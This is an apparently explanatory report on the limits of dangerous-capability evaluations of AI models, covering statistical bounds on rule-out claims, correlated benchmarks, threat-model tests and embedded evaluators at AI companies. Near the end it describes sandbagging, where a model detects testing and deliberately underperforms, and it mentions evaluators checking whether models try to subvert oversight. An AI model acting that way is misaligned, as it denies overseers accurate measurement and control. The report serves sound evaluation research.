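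Tasks in a suite are seldom independent. Ten challenges may all depend on the same type of software flaw, and a model that cannot exploit it will fail all ten. If the tasks form families of size $m$, and results within a family have correlation $\rho$, survey statisticians would estimate the effective number of tasks as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For six families of ten with a within-family correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 60 / 5.5, or about 11. Using 11 instead of 60 in the earlier formula raises the bound from about 5% to 24%.

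This correlation step is an approximation, because the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ describes the variance of an average rather than the chance of seeing no successes at all. If each family has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 16%. If the tasks in a family always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only six results and the bound is 39%. An evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from a test in which the model failed every task, because the results don't vary, so the estimate has to come from other models that passed some of the tasks.

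None of these bounds covers kinds of task that the suite leaves out. If the suite represents a share $c$ of the relevant tasks, and $b$ is the bound for those, the model's success rate over all relevant tasks could be as high as

$$c\,b + (1-c)$$

If an evaluation covers 80% of the tasks attackers might choose, and the model succeeds on at most 5% of those, its overall success rate could still be as high as 24%, because it might succeed on all of the uncovered 20%. Adding more tasks of the same kinds could lower this bound towards 20% but no further. Even this assumes that attackers pick tasks at random, but they would presumably choose the ones the model does best.

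### The model as tested and the model as used

The statistics also apply only to the prompts, tools and training the model had when it was tested. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on ability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a model's performance is its best. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from information it comes across while working.

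They make a partial exception for misuse by people, because the evaluator only has to get more out of a model than an attacker could, not find everything it could do. Evaluators can have an advantage over attackers, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without safety training. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received what it called a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, though the measurement still depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The advantage shrinks if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, and it may not hold against a state even if it holds against an amateur.

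Barnett and Thiergart's view is logically correct, but a model's failures are still useful evidence. If a model fails easy versions of a task after weeks of serious elicitation, an amateur is unlikely to do much better with it. This supports the claim that a specific type of attacker couldn't use the model for a specific set of tasks with a given level of effort, but not the unqualified claim that the model lacks the ability.

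The claim also has to remain true until the next test. Developers' frameworks have relied on precursor abilities, which are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones and give warning. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the interval between tests, or one improvement may produce both at once. A better scaffold could do this without any change to the model.

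### What a common factor can and cannot add

The calculations so far have treated a model's performance outside the suite as completely unknown, but evaluators usually know something about it, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a benchmark from another category predicted how models ranked nearly as well as one from the same category.

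Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the cause with principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying scales that best account for a table of scores. It found one large component, which it interprets as general capability, and a second that was borderline significant compared with random data.

Epoch AI builds its capabilities index on this common ranking. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index to its expected score. The index can therefore predict results on a test the model has not taken, and it remains usable after individual benchmarks saturate. This helps support a rule-out claim. If a model fails a cyber suite and also has a low general index, excellent performance on cyberattacks outside the suite would be surprising.

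The same correlations limit how much an evaluator gains by adding more tests. Suppose every pair of benchmarks has a correlation $r$ of 0.68, and a dangerous ability is correlated with each of them to the same degree. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average of $k$ benchmarks reduces the uncertainty about that ability, measured as a standard deviation, to this fraction of its original size:

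$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{k\,r^2}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

| Benchmarks averaged | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 17 | 58% |
| No limit | 57% |

The first five benchmarks remove most of the uncertainty that benchmarks can remove about the dangerous ability, and the next twelve remove very little more. More than half of the total uncertainty remains however many benchmarks the evaluator runs, because it concerns the part of the ability that does not follow the common factor. Only testing that ability directly, or testing something close to it, would reduce the uncertainty further.

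The real correlations among current models are probably weaker than 0.68. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks with sparse results over a long period look more closely related than they otherwise would. It cites METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a difficult math test, as cases where current models differ despite high correlations. A release decision usually concerns a model close to its rivals in general capability, where the common factor helps least.

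Models with a high value on Epoch's second component do well on agentic tasks but relatively badly on vision and mathematics. Since dangerous-capability suites are mostly agentic, a general index could underestimate such a model on the tasks that matter for safety.

Researchers also disagree about the number of factors, having found between one and three in other collections of models and tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the psychologists' method to results from 39 models on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025. Krakauer stresses that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Models could therefore become capable of many more things while their scores on one test became less useful for predicting their scores on another. Evaluators who rely on the common factor should keep checking that these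 correlations still hold.

### Which lessons from the old suites still hold

Current evidence confirms that interface faults can look like inability. GPT-6 Astra failed most games when they ran live but passed most of the same games when they paused for it. Universe's games never paused for the agent. Missing software packages and scoring bugs have also lowered models' results in safety tests.

Tuning still affects scores, as it did in the Retro Contest, where changing three settings took an agent to second place. Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might need less help from scaffolds because developers would train them for agentic work, though they called this very uncertain. Models don't yet need less help with memory, since Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores still depended heavily on whether the scaffold preserved its reasoning. An evaluator should therefore treat a low score from a single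 scaffold as provisional.

Test items that resembled the training tasks inflated the old agents' scores, and the same happens with language models. For a rule-out claim, however, the similarity that matters is between the test items, because sixty near-copies of one task make the claim look much better supported than it is.

Rankings in the General Video Game AI competition shifted when the conditions changed, but the evidence from current models is mixed. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues ran a version in which the game sometimes replaced an agent's action while the simulator still carried out every action as chosen. The win rate of OLETS, the original leader, fell to 40%, about ten points lower than when the simulator included the noise. They still judged the competition fairly robust, since some agents beat others under almost all conditions. Rankings of current models also often survive corrections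 to a test, though agentic leaderboards seem less stable. A rule-out claim depends on an agent's level of ability rather than its rank, so the drop in OLETS's win rate would matter even if it had stayed in first place.

Fixed suites still lose their usefulness, and faster than before. Models completed Cybench, several of AISI's ranges and most of Anthropic's research tasks within a few years of the tests' creation. A suite that a model passes cannot produce a false rule-out claim about that model. The risk arises when the developer has to replace the suite with evidence that is harder to check.

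### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is that current language models are pretrained. When one fails after a fair trial, a lack of basic familiarity with the task is a less likely explanation than it was for Universe's agents. Because its scores on different tasks share a common factor, the failure is also more informative about similar tasks.

Human baselines help too, though they are not new. Researchers compared agents with people on Atari and Sonic, but those scores showed only how far behind the agents were. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, a scale that has some meaning outside the suite. If a model repeatedly fails tasks that take a professional ten minutes, an evaluator has some reason to doubt that it could manage a month-long project of the same kind. The scale does not transfer well between fields, and many of the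 times for the longest tasks are estimates.

Tests built from threat models are the best reason to reject a simple comparison between safety evaluations and the old suites. Designers of the old suites wanted variety and chose many games because they already existed. A test built from a threat model, as CSIS recommends, has to cover only what keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm, which is much narrower than intelligence in general.

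This approach also shows when a rule-out claim needs no test score. No model can supply an ordinary person with enriched uranium or centrifuges, however well it answers questions about them. Biology is less clear-cut. In August 2026, according to CSIS, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 that worked. They had specially tuned models, expert staff and a laboratory, so their success is little evidence of what a novice could do with a chatbot. Nor should a novice's failure reassure anyone about what a well-equipped laboratory could do.

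Threat models still depend on people thinking of the right threats, and AISI did not foresee all of Astra's routes through its hardest range.

A language model might detect that it is being evaluated and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. DQN could not do this, so safety testing is harder than anything in the old record. Further training on the test task can sometimes bring out the hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples of success to train on. People can supply those examples for known software flaws, but not for a kind of attack that no one has discovered.

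Pretraining changed what agents bring to a task, so the old suites are a weak guide to training today's agents. They are a much better guide to measurement, because problems such as correlated tasks, restrictive interfaces and missing conditions come from how people build tests.

### Fresh tasks, open ranges and expert judgement

The usual remedy for a suite that has become too easy is to add new tasks. In June 2026 Epoch AI and METR launched MirrorCode, in which a model can work for weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch, and some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the best model had scored 56%. MirrorCode therefore leaves some room for scores to rise, and it addresses the shortage of long tasks. But its tasks, like earlier ones, have clear goals that a developer could train for, and rebuilding an existing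 program involves little choice about what to build.

New tasks add the most when they change a condition that the existing tasks share. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues suggested expanding their collection with little effort by altering the rewards and reliability of its existing games, and asked whether the best agent might be the one that withstands such changes. A cyber evaluator could do the same by changing the tools or adding an active defender. The altered tasks would still belong to the same families as the originals, so they would reveal fragile results but add little to the effective number of tasks.

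Open-ended ranges let a model find its own way to the target, so the evaluator doesn't have to predict every step, but there are very few of these ranges. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at one range. If the correlation between attempts is 0.5, they count as fewer than two independent tests under the approximation above, and the upper bound on success at similar ranges is 81%. Ten attempts at each of several ranges would be far more informative than 100 attempts at one.

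Expert judgement can account for routes that an evaluation omits, physical obstacles and a model's performance in daily work, but its error rate is the hardest to measure of all the remedies. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. This is a good reason to have outsiders review expert judgement, provided they can see the evidence.

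### Evaluators inside the companies

By autumn 2026, several evaluators were arguing that they could not see enough from outside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which tests of the model alone will not cover.

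Anthropic announced its terms for independent evaluators on October 15. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun to give METR staff "employee-like access" so that outsiders can assess information too sensitive to publish. The six-member team uses company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

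OpenAI followed in November with four narrower agreements, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators published some of the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the others at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
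|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
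| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The restrictions matter as much as the access. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refuses. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

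Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks evaluators discover what they have missed by talking to staff. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and their planned work but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

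Access of this kind can improve elicitation and coverage for rule-out claims. An evaluator who sees earlier versions of a model and the raw records of its tests can check whether a score of zero reflects inability, a broken task or a refusal. Staff can point out uses of the model that no suite includes. Access does not supply the missing long tasks or change the statistical limits. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

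Evaluators' independence is also unsettled. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It has engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its independence will be harder to establish than that of a non-profit that takes no payment. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

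In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on private access. Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers are still working out which methods are good, and for that they need to see and criticise one another's evidence. Anthropic answers that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, but withholding them leaves the public depending on the evaluator's judgement where the methods are least settled.

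METR had the right to disclose whether its findings on research acceleration at Anthropic depended on redacted information. Readers of its assessment therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. Transluce's agreement allows less public disclosure about models used only inside OpenAI. If Transluce's staff find that OpenAI's tests missed a problem in one of these models, the board's committee will learn the details but the public will not.
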